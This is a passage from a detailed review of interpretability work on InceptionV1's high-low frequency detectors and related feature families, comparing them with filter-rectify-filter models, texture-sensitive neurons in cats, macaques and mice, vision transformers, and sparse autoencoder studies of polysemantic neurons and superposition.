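R(x) = Σ_c Σ_u w_c(u) · max(0, (g_c ∗ I)(x + u))

where g_c ∗ I is the result of applying small filter c to the image and w_c(u) is the weight the larger filter gives to that result at offset u.

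Malik and Perona (1990) proposed an early model of this kind in *Preattentive texture discrimination with early vision mechanisms*, and several other groups published similar ones around the same time. The 1990 model applies a bank of filters to the image and half-wave rectifies the results to represent the output of cells in the first visual area of the cortex. Strong responses then suppress weaker ones nearby. Wide "odd-symmetric" mechanisms, which are positive on one side and negative on the other, then find the texture boundaries. According to Malik and Perona, the model can predict how noticeable a texture boundary will be in any greyscale image.

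The table sets the model beside the circuit in InceptionV1.

| Step | Filter-rectify-filter | High-low frequency circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Small filters | a bank of oriented filters | mostly Gabor filters in conv2d0 |
| Rectification | negative values become zero, or the model squares them or takes their size | ReLU |
| Pooling | some models average neighbouring outputs | conv2d1 and conv2d2 combine Gabor outputs into detectors of fine and coarse texture |
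| Larger filter | positive on one side, negative on the other | fine texture positive on one side and negative on the other, coarse texture the reverse |
| Direction of the change | some models discard it | mixed3a keeps it, and boundary detectors in mixed3b discard it |

The circuit is therefore a filter-rectify-filter model with extra layers in the middle. Its second group of inputs, for coarse texture, distinguishes it from a model with only fine-scale filters.

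DiMattina and Baker (2019), in *Modeling second-order boundary perception*, wrote the model as a small neural network and fitted it to human judgements, a year before the OpenAI group first described the high-low frequency detectors. People looked at textures whose contrast was higher on one side of a diagonal and said which way the diagonal leaned. In the network, fine-scale Gabor filters fed two larger filters, one for each answer. DiMattina and Baker fixed the Gabor filters and used an optimisation program to fit the larger filters' weights to people's answers.

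In all ten observers, the fitted weights resembled a step, with one sign everywhere on one side of the diagonal and the opposite sign everywhere on the other. Each high-low frequency detector has weights with the same basic layout. When people instead judged a slight tilt away from vertical, they relied mainly on the texture near the boundary, so the best weights depend on the task.

A further experiment used textures with elements at two orientations. The results favoured a model in which the larger filters combine fine patterns of different orientations over one that keeps those patterns in separate channels until later. The high-low frequency detectors do something similar, since the groups of neurons that provide their input respond to fine or coarse texture at almost any angle.

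Vision scientists still dispute how well the filter-rectify-filter model describes human vision. Kingdom and Keeble (2000) tested textures containing two overlaid patterns of changing orientation. People had difficulty detecting the patterns when both consisted of the same small elements. When the elements of one had twice the spatial frequency of the other, people detected them much more easily and saw two transparent, interwoven patterns. Kingdom and Keeble argued that existing filter-rectify-filter models could not explain this result. Even if they were right and the model is an incomplete account of human vision, it described this kind of computation long before anyone found it in InceptionV1.

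In the even simpler "simple-channels" model, people see two regions as separate if and only if the regions differ enough in the spatial frequencies and orientations they contain. *Complex (second-order, Non-Fourier) channels*, a page on Columbia University's website, reports, citing papers from 1989 to 1992, that this model failed badly in tests on several kinds of texture. Researchers added further stages because of this failure. A difference in spatial frequency was thus one of the first things texture researchers considered, so it is hard to call the idea undocumented.

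### Neurons that respond to texture boundaries

The first evidence that single cells detect these boundaries came from cats. Recordings from the 1990s found neurons in area 18 of the visual cortex that respond both to ordinary brightness borders and to borders where only the contrast of a fine texture changes. *Neuronal Responses to Texture-Defined Form in Macaque Visual Area V2* (El-Shamayleh and Movshon, 2011) reports that some of these cells preferred similar orientations for both kinds of border. Work published in 1998 found that the fine-scale inputs to such cells also have preferred orientations, which have no fixed relation to the orientation of the border.

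El-Shamayleh and Movshon looked for similar cells in V2, the second visual area of the macaque. They used patterns like herringbone fabric, in which fine stripes lean one way in some bands and the opposite way in the bands between. The stripes were at 45 degrees to the bands, so the researchers could rotate the whole pattern to tell whether a neuron was responding to the stripes or the bands. Most of the 128 neurons responded to the stripes. In some, the bands altered the response to the stripes, but only a few neurons responded to the bands themselves. This agreed with brain-imaging studies in people, which had found the clearest texture signals in later areas.

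Three years later, Hallum and Movshon got a very different result with a different pattern. They showed each neuron its preferred grating and varied the contrast across space, so that the stripes faded in and out. In V1, 36 of 60 neurons (60%) were selective for the orientation of the contrast change, as were 32 of 74 (43%) in V2. About seven of the 134 would pass their significance threshold by chance.

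They traced the selectivity partly to surround suppression, in which stimulation just outside a neuron's main receptive field reduces its response. In many neurons the suppression was stronger on one side. Such a neuron fires most when the grating covers its centre but not the suppressive side. Similarly, fine texture excites a high-low frequency detector on one side and inhibits it on the other. Other neurons were selective because their excitatory region was elongated.

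*Cross-orientation suppression in visual area V2* reports a comparable arrangement from a different analysis, based on responses to patches of greyscale photographs in three awake macaques. In that study, 34% of the V2 neurons fitted a model whose second layer adds its inputs at some positions and subtracts them at others. The paper notes that this kind of subtraction can help detect texture borders.

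These cells need not work as the filter-rectify-filter model proposes. In *Orientation-Cue Invariant Population Responses to Contrast-Modulated and Phase-Reversed Contour Stimuli*, An, Gong and colleagues (2014) used an energy model to reproduce population responses in V1 and V2. They concluded that these areas initially process second-order contours through linear filters tuned to space and time. However, *A Two-Stage Cascade Model of BOLD Responses in Human Visual Cortex* supports a further stage in people. Its model of brain-scan signals includes a step that measures how unevenly contrast is spread over a region, and this step had a much stronger effect in V2 and V3 than in V1.

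The recordings show that the visual cortex has neurons that respond to texture boundaries, but not that any of them is a high-low frequency detector, mainly because of the patterns used. El-Shamayleh and Movshon varied orientation across the border, and Hallum and Movshon varied contrast. A high-low frequency detector would respond where a fine texture fades out, but so would a cell that compares only the amount of fine texture on its two sides. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would need to put fine and coarse patterns of equal contrast side by side.

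### Colour contrast and the remaining families

Colour contrast has the clearest precedent, in what neuroscientists call double-opponent cells. These neurons in the visual cortex respond in opposite ways to two colours, and their preference reverses across the receptive field. For example, red might excite a cell and green inhibit it in one part of the field, with the reverse in another. Such a cell responds well to a border between red and green and poorly to a uniform area of either. A colour-contrast detector in conv2d0 has the same arrangement of weights.

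The opponent-colour family did not surprise the OpenAI group. Computer vision had borrowed opponent colours from biology by 2004. Martin and colleagues described each pixel's colour by two numbers, one from red to green and the other from yellow to blue, because the human visual system has similar opponent channels. Comparing the two halves of the disc on each number separately worked as well as comparing full two-dimensional histograms, which needed 25 times as many bins.

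The black-and-white versus colour detectors in mixed3a have partial precedents. Grey is zero on both of the two opponent scales, so the 2004 colour measurement would detect a border between grey and a colour, but would not distinguish it from a border between two colours. A colour histogram can also show that a whole photograph is grey, since every pixel falls into the grey bins. Neither method had a unit for detecting the absence of colour at a particular place.

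Oriented fur detectors respond to parted fur, where the hairs lean one way on one side of the parting and the other way on the other. The herringbone patterns shown to macaques in experiments have the same kind of border, which is a standard example in research on second-order vision. The experiments did not involve fur, so they are a precedent only for the geometry.

Research on V4, a later visual area, is the most promising place to look for earlier descriptions of triangle and evolute detectors. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* cites Pasupathy and Connor's 2001 study of V4 neurons tuned to the shape of an outline at a particular position, and a 2019 study of clusters of V4 neurons for curves and corners. An evolute detector, which responds to curves facing away from the centre of its receptive field, is broadly this type of neuron, but that general similarity is weaker evidence than a cell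 with the same preference would be.

| Family | Closest earlier work | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Colour contrast | double-opponent cells, opponent-colour measurements | already known, and expected |
| Texture contrast | texture differences between half-discs, filter-rectify-filter models | already known |
| Boundaries | the detector of Martin and colleagues | closely anticipated, including most of the cues |
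| High-low frequency | research on spatial-frequency borders, filter-rectify-filter models | the border and the method were known; a cell or program with the same paired weights is not established |
| Black and white versus colour | colour histograms, opponent-colour measurements | partly anticipated |
| Oriented fur | borders between textures of different orientation | geometry known, use for fur not established |
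| Triangles and evolutes | V4 neurons for corners and outline shape | undecided |

### Why the researchers were surprised

Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the high-low frequency detectors had confused them at first but seemed simple and elegant in retrospect. They also suggested that the family might be a small success for the hope that neural networks can teach people better abstractions, since it was a natural and useful feature that the researchers "didn't anticipate in advance".

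The researchers hadn't expected these features, but other people might have. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* cites several studies of cells that respond to curves, corners and complex patterns, but no work on texture segmentation or second-order vision. The researchers instead drew parallels with photography, which has a word, bokeh, for the quality of out-of-focus areas, and with virtual reality, where blur can convey depth or, if designers handle it badly, cause nausea. These examples led them to suggest that frequency detection might be common in both natural and artificial vision. Texture researchers had already been studying a version of that idea for about thirty years.

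Blur at a single edge is a related cue that is easy to confuse with a difference in frequency between two regions. A program can estimate defocus from how gradually brightness changes across an edge, without examining the texture on either side. A high-low frequency detector compares the two regions, so it can respond even where both are in focus. Research on texture is therefore a closer precedent than research on edge sharpness.

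A specialist in second-order vision could have predicted in 2014 that InceptionV1 was capable of detecting texture borders, because its first layer would probably learn Gabor filters, ReLU would rectify their outputs, and later filters would cover a wider area. The specialist would have found it much harder to predict whether training would produce such detectors. Martin and colleagues trained their classifier on boundaries people had drawn, and DiMattina and Baker fitted theirs to people's judgements about boundaries. The only labels InceptionV1 received were the categories of the photographs, yet fifteen neurons in mixed3a learned to detect changes in spatial frequency.

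## The same features in other networks and in mouse brains

Another network trained on the same task as InceptionV1 might learn different features, in which case the catalogue would describe only a single set of weights. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues compared this to a world in which every species had cells with completely different organelles. Biologists there might study a few important species and give up on a general science of cells. If features recur across networks, researchers could compile what the essay calls a "periodic table of visual features" and apply it to each new model.

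### High-low frequency detectors in other convolutional networks

In 2020, Olah and colleagues showed curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50 beside those from InceptionV1. VGG19 is a plain stack of small filters, and ResNetV2-50 adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input past that layer. The researchers called their evidence that the same features form in different networks "anecdotal" because they had not yet put enough work into comparing networks.

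They also explained why correlated activity would not prove that two networks share a feature. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies fire on many of the same photographs. A convincing demonstration would establish what the feature detects in each network and then show that similar weights produce it.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* partly addressed this in 2021. The table combines its results with the examples from 2020. Depth is a layer's position divided by the number of layers in the network.

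| Network | High-low frequency detectors | Depth | Fine and coarse factors in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | fifteen in mixed3a | 33% | yes |
| AlexNet | yes | 29% | yes |
| ResNetV2-50 | yes | 29% | yes |
| InceptionV4 | yes | 33% | not reported |
| InceptionV3 | not shown separately | – | yes |
| VGG19 | yes, in 2020 | not given | not reported |
| AlexNet trained on places | three candidates | not given | not reported |

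The detectors in the other networks are also single neurons, and the families in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50 each cover all 360 degrees. The detectors' relative depths are strikingly similar for networks of such different sizes, but the comparison is imprecise. AlexNet has only eight layers, so moving its detectors by one layer would change their relative depth by at least 12 percentage points.

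The researchers matched the detectors by their feature visualizations, placing each one beside its closest counterpart in InceptionV1. Searching hundreds of neurons for the best match will turn up some resemblance, and the article gives no tuning curves for the other networks. The weights are better evidence. When the researchers factorized the weights leading to the detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, they again found one group of inputs for fine patterns and one for coarse patterns, with nearly opposite effects at each position. The method returns two groups whenever it is set to two, but it doesn't force them to divide by frequency.

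These networks are still similar, since they all slide filters across an image and all learned to classify labelled photographs. The version of AlexNet trained on places classifies scenes instead of objects, but the article offers only three "candidate" detectors there. The article predicts that the family will appear with most practical datasets, but accepts that someone could design an artificial dataset that would not produce it.

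### Curves and colour in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers, and uses an operation called attention to pass information between patches, including distant ones. A feature that appears in both vision transformers and convolutional networks is therefore less likely to be a by-product of the sliding filters that convolutional networks use.

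*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* covers three vision transformers. The first learned from labelled photographs, and the second, CLIP, learned to match images with captions. The third, DINOv2, is self-supervised, so it learned from images without labels or captions. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract features from every layer, and people examined 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in all.

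The researchers used artificial curves to measure the curve detectors' tuning curves, as in the work on InceptionV1. Each curve detector in the second layer of the first model responded most strongly to curves at a particular angle, and together they covered the full range of angles.

The researchers also traced how the model builds a detector for the upper half of a round shape. Colour-contrast features combine into a line detector, line detectors combine into a simple curve detector, and curves and lines then combine into the final feature. Lines at different angles also combine into curve detectors in CLIP and DINOv2. Curve detectors come closest to meeting the standard that Olah and colleagues set in 2020, because the evidence for them includes both tuning curves and a circuit.

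The correspondence is not exact. The transformer's features are combinations of neurons, whereas the original curve detectors are single neurons. Some early features also depend on where the patches fall. For example, one detector for L-shaped corners fires when a corner fits inside a patch but not when the same corner is split between patches.

The circuit is also evidence that transformers have colour-contrast features. The number of these features is unknown because the researchers' "colour" category includes both abrupt colour changes and areas of uniform colour.

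None of the study's categories corresponds to high-low frequency detectors. Annotators could have put such a feature under "texture" or "miscellaneous", or the sample could have missed the family. One feature in the fourth layer of the first model is numbered 1,438, so the 200 sampled features are at most about 14% of that layer. If the sample was random and the layer contained a family of fifteen, the sample would include about two of them on average, with roughly a one in ten chance of including none.

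### Frequency in self-supervised models

No published study appears to have tested transformers or self-supervised models for high-low frequency detectors. Research on frequency in these models has instead examined how much fine or coarse detail a whole layer or model retains.

*Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested image models on photographs filtered to leave only patterns that repeat at least 32 times across the image. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's output, using 16 examples per category. Average accuracy over 11 datasets was 56.1% with DINOv3 and 49.5% with DINOv2, which are both self-supervised, and 44.7% with SigLIP and 36.7% with CLIP, which both learned from images paired with text.

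A model must retain fine detail to compare a fine region with a coarse one, but it could retain a great deal of detail without having any feature that makes this comparison. These scores therefore show only that the necessary detail is available.

*Beyond Compression* (2026) studies where in a network information about different frequencies becomes easier or harder to read out. It cites earlier work arguing that attention gradually weakens high frequencies as an image passes through a transformer. If so, the early layers are the most promising place to look for high-low frequency detectors. The test would be simple, because researchers could replace the artificial curves with the half-fine, half-coarse patterns already used on InceptionV1.

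### A predictive model of each mouse neuron

Olah and colleagues also speculated in *Zoom In* that artificial networks might predict features that biologists did not yet know about, which biologists could then find in brains. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors were a candidate. They wrote that a successful prediction of this kind would be "extremely strong evidence" that features are universal.

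*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, Nature Neuroscience, February 2026) describes neurons that resemble these detectors. The study was about invariance, the ways an image can change while a neuron keeps responding strongly, and was not designed to test the prediction. Ding (2022) presented earlier work from the project at a conference as *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*. Phase invariance means that a neuron keeps responding when a pattern shifts sideways, as complex cells do.

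An inception loop alternates between recording from an animal and experimenting on a model of its neurons. Despite the name, it does not use InceptionV1. On the first day, the researchers showed an awake mouse 5,100 greyscale photographs from ImageNet for half a second each. They recorded thousands of neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, using a microscope that detects a fluorescent protein that glows when a neuron is active.

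Overnight, they trained four small convolutional networks to predict every neuron's response to any image, allowing for the mouse's eye movements, pupil size and running. They tested the average of the four networks' predictions on 100 photographs held out of training and shown ten times each. A neuron's response to the same image varies, and even a perfect model could not match the recordings exactly, so they divided the correlation between predicted and recorded responses by the highest correlation this noise would allow. Across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice, the median result was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect.

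They then used the model to synthesise images for each neuron, much as researchers do in feature visualization. They first optimised one best image, starting from noise. From this they produced 20 further images that differed as much as possible but still had a predicted response of at least 85% of the best image's. The program minimised

L = (1/n) Σ_i max(0.85 − r_i / r_best, 0) − λ · min_(i,j) d(I_i, I_j)

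where n is 20, r_i is the predicted response to image I_i, r_best is the predicted response to the best image, and d measures how much two images differ in their pixels. The first term disappears once every image reaches 85%. The second rewards the program for separating the two most similar images, and λ sets how much this counts.

Ding and colleagues reduced the risk of the extreme activations seen in InceptionV1 by fixing the average brightness and contrast of their synthesised images at levels typical of photographs. They also used the model to search 41 million pieces of photographs. Only 0.006% reached 85% of the predicted response to the best image, but those pieces closely resembled the synthesised images.

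### Responses measured in living mice

On the second day, the researchers found the same neurons again and showed the mice the synthesised images. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the 20 varied images evoked on average 75% of the response to the best image, less than the 85% the model had predicted.

The researchers tested whether the varied images worked only because they were still fairly similar to the best image. They made control images that were even closer to the best image, pixel by pixel, but differed from it in random directions. These evoked only 55% of the response to the varied images, and pieces of photographs chosen for their closeness to the best image evoked 63%. The neurons therefore tolerated only particular changes to the best image.

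For many neurons, the 20 images had the same pattern in one part of the receptive field, while the other part contained what looked like different pieces of a single texture. Ding and colleagues turned this observation into a formula:

image = m_F · B + m_V · T

B is the neuron's best image and T is a random piece of an optimised texture. The masks m_F and m_V select the fixed and variable parts of the field.

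In living mice, these two-part images evoked 86% of the response to the original varied images. Images that filled the whole field with an optimised texture evoked only 31%, so most of these neurons were not simply texture detectors.

Both parts contributed to the response. Hiding the fixed part of the best image reduced the response to 74%, and hiding the variable part reduced it to 33%. These figures probably understate each part's contribution, because some of the hidden part remained visible near the border.

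The contents also affected the response. Replacing the fixed pattern with pieces of random photographs reduced the response to 55%. Replacing the texture with a different neuron's texture reduced it to 74%, so a neuron responds more strongly to its own texture but still fairly well to others.

These averages come from selected neurons, not a random sample of V1. In nine of the 14 mice, the researchers chose neurons that tolerated relatively large changes. In the other five, they chose at random from the roughly 79% of recorded neurons that responded reliably and that the model predicted well. They report that the findings also held in this broader group. Electrode recordings in six mice gave similar measures of the two-part structure, so the structure is unlikely to be an artefact of the microscope.

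### Frequency preferences found only in the model

The results most relevant to high-low frequency detectors come from the model alone. Ding and colleagues analysed 1,200 randomly selected neurons from six mice and compared the frequency content of the two parts of each neuron's preferred images. The variable part had the higher median frequency in 76.5% of neurons, while 4.8% had a clear difference in the opposite direction.

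In a second test, the researchers inserted 10,000 pieces of bird photographs into one part of a neuron's best image and left the other part unchanged. Higher frequencies were associated with weaker predicted responses in 79.1% of neurons when the pieces went into the fixed part, and with stronger ones in 64.8% when they went into the variable part. These directions fit a high-low frequency detector, but the effects were small. The median correlations were −0.14 and 0.09, so for a typical neuron, median frequency accounted for about 2% of the variation in predicted response for the fixed part and less than 1% for the variable part.

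The researchers also tested whether the two parts line up with the outlines of objects, using 11,788 bird photographs in which people had marked each bird's outline. For 51.4% of neurons, the variable part matched the bird and the fixed part matched the background better in the 100 pieces that activated the neuron most than in random pieces. The match was worse for 4.9%.

A bird differs from its background in many ways, so the final test kept the outlines and replaced everything else with stripes. Some images had the same stripes throughout. In others, the stripes inside and outside the outline differed in frequency, orientation or both. The table gives the kind of image that activated each model neuron most.

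| Most activating image | Share of V1 neurons |
|---|---|
| Boundary with a change in frequency only | 39.2% |
| Boundary with a change in orientation only | 21.6% |
| Boundary with a change in both | 38.3% |
| Same stripes throughout | 0.9% |

The four sets of images were the same size, so random choice would give 25% in each row. For 77.5% of neurons, the preferred images changed in frequency across the boundary, and for 59.9% they changed in orientation, where chance would give 50% for each. Most simulated simple and complex cells put through the same procedure preferred uniform stripes, so the preference for boundaries does not come from the procedure itself.

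The variable part tended to match the finer stripes whether they filled the bird or the background. High-low frequency detectors likewise respond to the change in frequency rather than to the object.

The fine and coarse regions of these striped images also had equal contrast, unlike those in the images used for earlier recordings of texture-sensitive cells. But the researchers showed the images only to the model, so no one has confirmed the preference in a living mouse.

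The University of Göttingen's press release on the study, *How mice see* (2026), puts less emphasis on this distinction. In it, co-author Alexander Ecker says that the predicted images "are not fantasies of our AI model" and that experiments in mice confirmed the predicted properties. The experiments did confirm the two-part structure, but their support for the frequency preference is indirect. The images that activated the neurons usually had finer patterns in one part than in the other, but the parts also differed in shape and arrangement, so how much of the response was due to frequency cannot be determined.

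### How closely the mouse neurons match the detectors

Ding and colleagues wrote that the two-part structure "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors and may be common to biological and artificial vision. They based this comparison on descriptions of the two and did not measure their similarity. The two do share a basic resemblance, but they also differ in several ways.

The most important difference is that the coarse inputs to the network's detectors respond at almost any angle, while a two-part mouse neuron prefers a particular coarse pattern in a particular position. Ding and colleagues tried an alternative description in which both parts responded to shifted textures, which is closer to how the network's detectors appear to work. The resulting images were less similar to the original varied images and activated the neurons less well. This suggests that the mouse neurons are more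 selective on the coarse side, although nobody has run the same analysis on InceptionV1's detectors.

The proportions also differ. High-low frequency detectors make up 6% of the neurons in mixed3a, while 76.5% of the modelled mouse neurons had the frequency bias. A trait shared by three quarters of the modelled neurons looks more like a general tendency than a family in the catalogue's sense. The diversity of the 20 images also varied continuously from neuron to neuron, with no gap separating two-part neurons from the rest. A small family of close matches could exist within this population, but the study did not look for one or test whether the neurons' preferred directions cover the full circle.

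The photographs were greyscale, so the study provides no evidence about the colour families.

The mouse results weaken one possible explanation of the network's detectors, that they are a response to how cameras focus, which leaves many ImageNet backgrounds blurred. Laboratory mice do not grow up looking at photographs, so if their neurons really do prefer frequency boundaries, there is probably a more general reason, perhaps that texture helps separate objects from their surroundings. Ding and colleagues cite behavioural evidence that mice use texture in this way, and a 1986 study which found that people often see the higher-frequency region as the object.

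Even a confirmed match might not be the "extremely strong evidence" that Olah and colleagues hoped for, because they had in mind features unknown to biology, and physiologists had already found cells that respond to texture boundaries. The mouse study was also not completely separate from the earlier work. It cites *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, and *Zoom In* thanks Sophia Sanborn, one of the study's authors, for discussing its connections with neuroscience. These links don't affect the recordings, but they make the parallel less of an independent rediscovery.

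### A stronger test

The most direct test would be to measure the same tuning curves in living mice as in InceptionV1, with equal contrast on the fine and coarse sides. Showing the mice a few more patterns would distinguish high-low frequency detectors from other neurons that respond to fine texture. The table gives the responses expected from simple versions of four kinds of neuron.

| Pattern | High-low frequency detector, fine side left | Neuron that compares only fine texture | Boundary detector that ignores direction | Neuron for fine texture on the left |
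|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine left, coarse right | strong | strong | strong | strong |
| Coarse left, fine right | none | none | strong | none |
| Fine throughout | none | none | none | strong |
| Fine left, blank right | moderate | strong | strong | strong |

The existing recordings include a condition similar to the last row. Hiding the fixed part reduced the average response to 74%, which would be unexpected if these neurons responded only to fine texture on one side. But the fixed part contained a particular pattern, so the response may have dropped because that pattern was missing, not because the neurons respond to coarse texture in general.

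The test should also look for images that suppress a neuron. Ding and colleagues focused on images that evoke strong responses. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* uses similar predictive models of macaque and mouse neurons to study both the features that excite a neuron and those that suppress it. For a high-low frequency detector, the mirror image of the preferred pattern should be among the most suppressive. In InceptionV1, the ReLU reduces the output to zero when a neuron is suppressed this way, but a living neuron that is active at rest could fire below its resting rate.

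A second test would apply the mouse analysis to InceptionV1. Ding and colleagues have done something similar with 60 simulated simple cells and 60 simulated complex cells. They generated noisy responses to 5,000 photographs, trained a predictive model on them, and synthesised images as if the cells were real. They could do the same with all 256 neurons in mixed3a. If the fifteen high-low frequency detectors combined a fixed coarse part with a variable fine part, as the mouse neurons do, and the other families did not, the test would quantify the resemblance. If most of mixed3a had that structure, the resemblance would have little to do with this family.

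Evidence about wiring would be harder to get, but it would come closest to the standard Olah and colleagues set for comparing circuits. Ding and colleagues also used MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from more than 75,000 neurons in a mouse with a map of their connections made by electron microscopy. They measured how varied each neuron's 20 images were, on a scale where an ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell scores 1. Across 706 connected pairs, the receiving neuron scored an average of 0.16 higher than the sending neuron, compared with 0.14 for pairs that came close to each other without connecting.

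This small difference fits the idea that neurons become more tolerant by combining inputs, as InceptionV1's complex Gabor detectors do. But the analysis included only 19 sending neurons, all excitatory, and it did not trace the inputs to the two parts of a receptive field. Looking for a circuit like InceptionV1's in a mouse would require recordings of which frequencies the input neurons prefer and a map that includes the inhibitory neurons.

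## Whether single neurons are the right things to name

Most labels in the catalogue belong to individual neurons. In 2020 the OpenAI group recognized that a feature could be a combination of neurons, which they called a direction, but they usually worked with one neuron at a time. Researchers have since divided the same layers in other ways. Some neurons left unclassified in the catalogue turned out to be mixtures of several simpler features, and the best-known family, the curve detectors, may be a single feature spread over many neurons.

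### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. The standard example is neuron 55 in mixed4e, which responds to both cats and cars. Olah and colleagues ruled out a subtle property shared by the two, because the neuron's feature visualizations show cats and cars as separate patterns.

Neurons with several meanings make circuits hard to read. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, and nobody can examine these one at a time.

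One circuit suggests how polysemantic neurons arise. A neuron in mixed4c detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no equivalent car neuron, and the car signal goes instead to several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so difficulty in telling them apart cannot explain the mixture. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons for more important tasks.

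Two neurons can carry three features. In an invented example, neuron A fires for one kind of dog, neuron B fires for another, and both fire for a car. Three neurons in the next layer recover the features by applying ReLU to A − B, B − A and A + B − 1.

| In the image | A | B | First dog: A − B | Second dog: B − A | Car: A + B − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
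| Second kind of dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both kinds of dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The scheme works unless the two kinds of dog appear together, in which case the next layer wrongly detects a car. Anyone who labelled neuron A from the photographs that activate it most would find both dogs and cars and might give up on naming it, although every feature in the example is simple.

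Large layers have much more room for features to share neurons. A layer of 480 neurons has at most 480 directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Features that rarely occur together can use these directions with little interference.

Neurons can also be polysemantic when a layer has one for every feature. With two features and two neurons, for instance, one feature could produce the outputs (1, 0.5) and the other (0.5, 1), so both neurons would fire for both features. Whether or not the layer has enough neurons, such a feature corresponds to a pattern of activity across them, and a label for one neuron won't describe it.

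### Finding the mixtures with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder searches for these patterns automatically. It takes the activity of a layer at one position in the image, a list of numbers x, and approximates it as

x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) · d_i

where b is a constant list, each d_i is a learned direction (a fixed pattern across the neurons), and f_i(x) is the strength of feature i. The strengths come from a weighted sum followed by ReLU, so they are never negative. Training reduces

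‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x) · ‖d_i‖

where x̂ is the approximation. The first term measures the error. The second charges for every active feature, and λ sets the price, so the model learns to explain each list with few features at a time.

In the example with dogs and cars, the two dog features, each with strength 1, could produce the activity (1, 1), with a penalty of 2λ. A car feature whose direction has length 1 and points equally along A and B could produce the same activity with strength 1.41, with a penalty of only 1.41λ. Because the penalty is lower and the activity is the same in both cases, the autoencoder would use the car feature even for a photograph of both dogs, the same mistake the next layer would make.

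For *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton trained one of these models on each of the five layers of early vision. The models had two to eight times as many features as inputs, and each learned from 5 billion samples of activity, drawn more often from positions where the layer was most active. Gorton used only the 3×3 branch of mixed3a and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b.

Neuron 44 in conv2d1 had no category in the 2020 catalogue. The autoencoder divided it into features for brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. The catalogue already had families for the last two in this layer, but none for brightness gradients. A search of single neurons can evidently miss a whole kind of feature in a layer if no neuron is devoted to it.

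The catalogue labels neuron 376 in mixed3b a boundary detector, which is correct but incomplete. According to Gorton, the neuron prefers boundaries with fur on one side. The autoencoder separated it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one at the same orientation.

The clearest case of splitting is neuron 359 in mixed3b, a "double curve" detector that responds to curves at two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features: one for left curves, one for right curves and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a higher λ. As λ rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the two single-curve features rose.

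This is good evidence for Gorton's suspicion. If the two curves usually appeared together in photographs, a higher sparsity penalty should have favoured the combined feature, just as it favours the car feature over two dog features. But the trend is based on three autoencoders and one neuron.

Gorton also tested the curve features with artificial curves of many orientations and radii, as the OpenAI group had done with neurons. Some features closely matched known curve detectors. Others responded at orientations where no neuron did, filling gaps in the family.

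Gorton calls the paper "a very early report" and presents chosen examples. Gorton thought they were typical but did not try to show this systematically, so nobody knows what share of the catalogue's unplaced neurons would become clear in the same way. The individual examples are better supported than most labels from 2020, because Gorton sampled photographs from ten levels of each feature's activation, not just the top.

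Training on one branch at a time also hid some features. When Gorton later trained an autoencoder on all of mixed3b, no feature lay entirely within the 5×5 branch. The most concentrated feature had about 80% of its positive weight there, and curve detectors were among the most concentrated.

### The number of slices depends on the method

It is unclear how to count the extra curve detectors. If a larger autoencoder finds more of them, it may be finding features that were already in the network, or it may just be dividing the same features more finely.

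Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, tested this with artificial data in which the right answer was known. A feature manifold is a feature that varies continuously along one or more dimensions, such as the angle of a curve. They trained autoencoders with different numbers of features to reproduce points on their simplest manifold, a circle. Each autoencoder divided the circle into arcs, one per feature, so the arcs were shorter with 24 features than with 4. Adding features could keep improving the training score until there were dozens of them, although the data contained only one circle.

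This behaviour could be costly. Suppose that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on each feature falls as n^−β when the autoencoder devotes n of its N learned features to it. If β is smaller than α, the number of distinct features discovered grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, an autoencoder ten times as large would discover only about 5.4 times as many features and use the rest of its capacity to divide common features more finely. In one simulation, where only the most common feature was continuous, an autoencoder with 100 million learned features discovered just 3 million distinct ones.

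However, the slicing largely stopped when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a curve could be faint or strong. Adding features beyond about two per dimension, or four for a circle, then helped the autoencoders little. Michaud and colleagues regard this as the more realistic case and the best argument that slicing may not be a serious problem in practice.

In an autoencoder with 7,680 features trained on mixed3b, a substantial fraction of the features had almost the same direction as another feature. Fine slicing would produce such pairs, but this type of autoencoder also has little incentive to avoid learning the same feature twice, so the result does not show which explanation is correct.

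Gorton's model of rotated photographs, which had recovered many of the catalogue's families, can be used to study orientation without counting slices. Gorton compared single features with rotated versions of themselves. The curve features matched only after a full turn, while a line feature also matched after half a turn. Gorton could therefore find in one learned feature a symmetry that the OpenAI group had found by lining up the members of a family.

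### How several neurons can share one circle

The next step is to treat the whole circle as the feature. Suppose that a curve at angle θ corresponds to the point (cos θ, sin θ), and that a neuron with preferred angle φ computes

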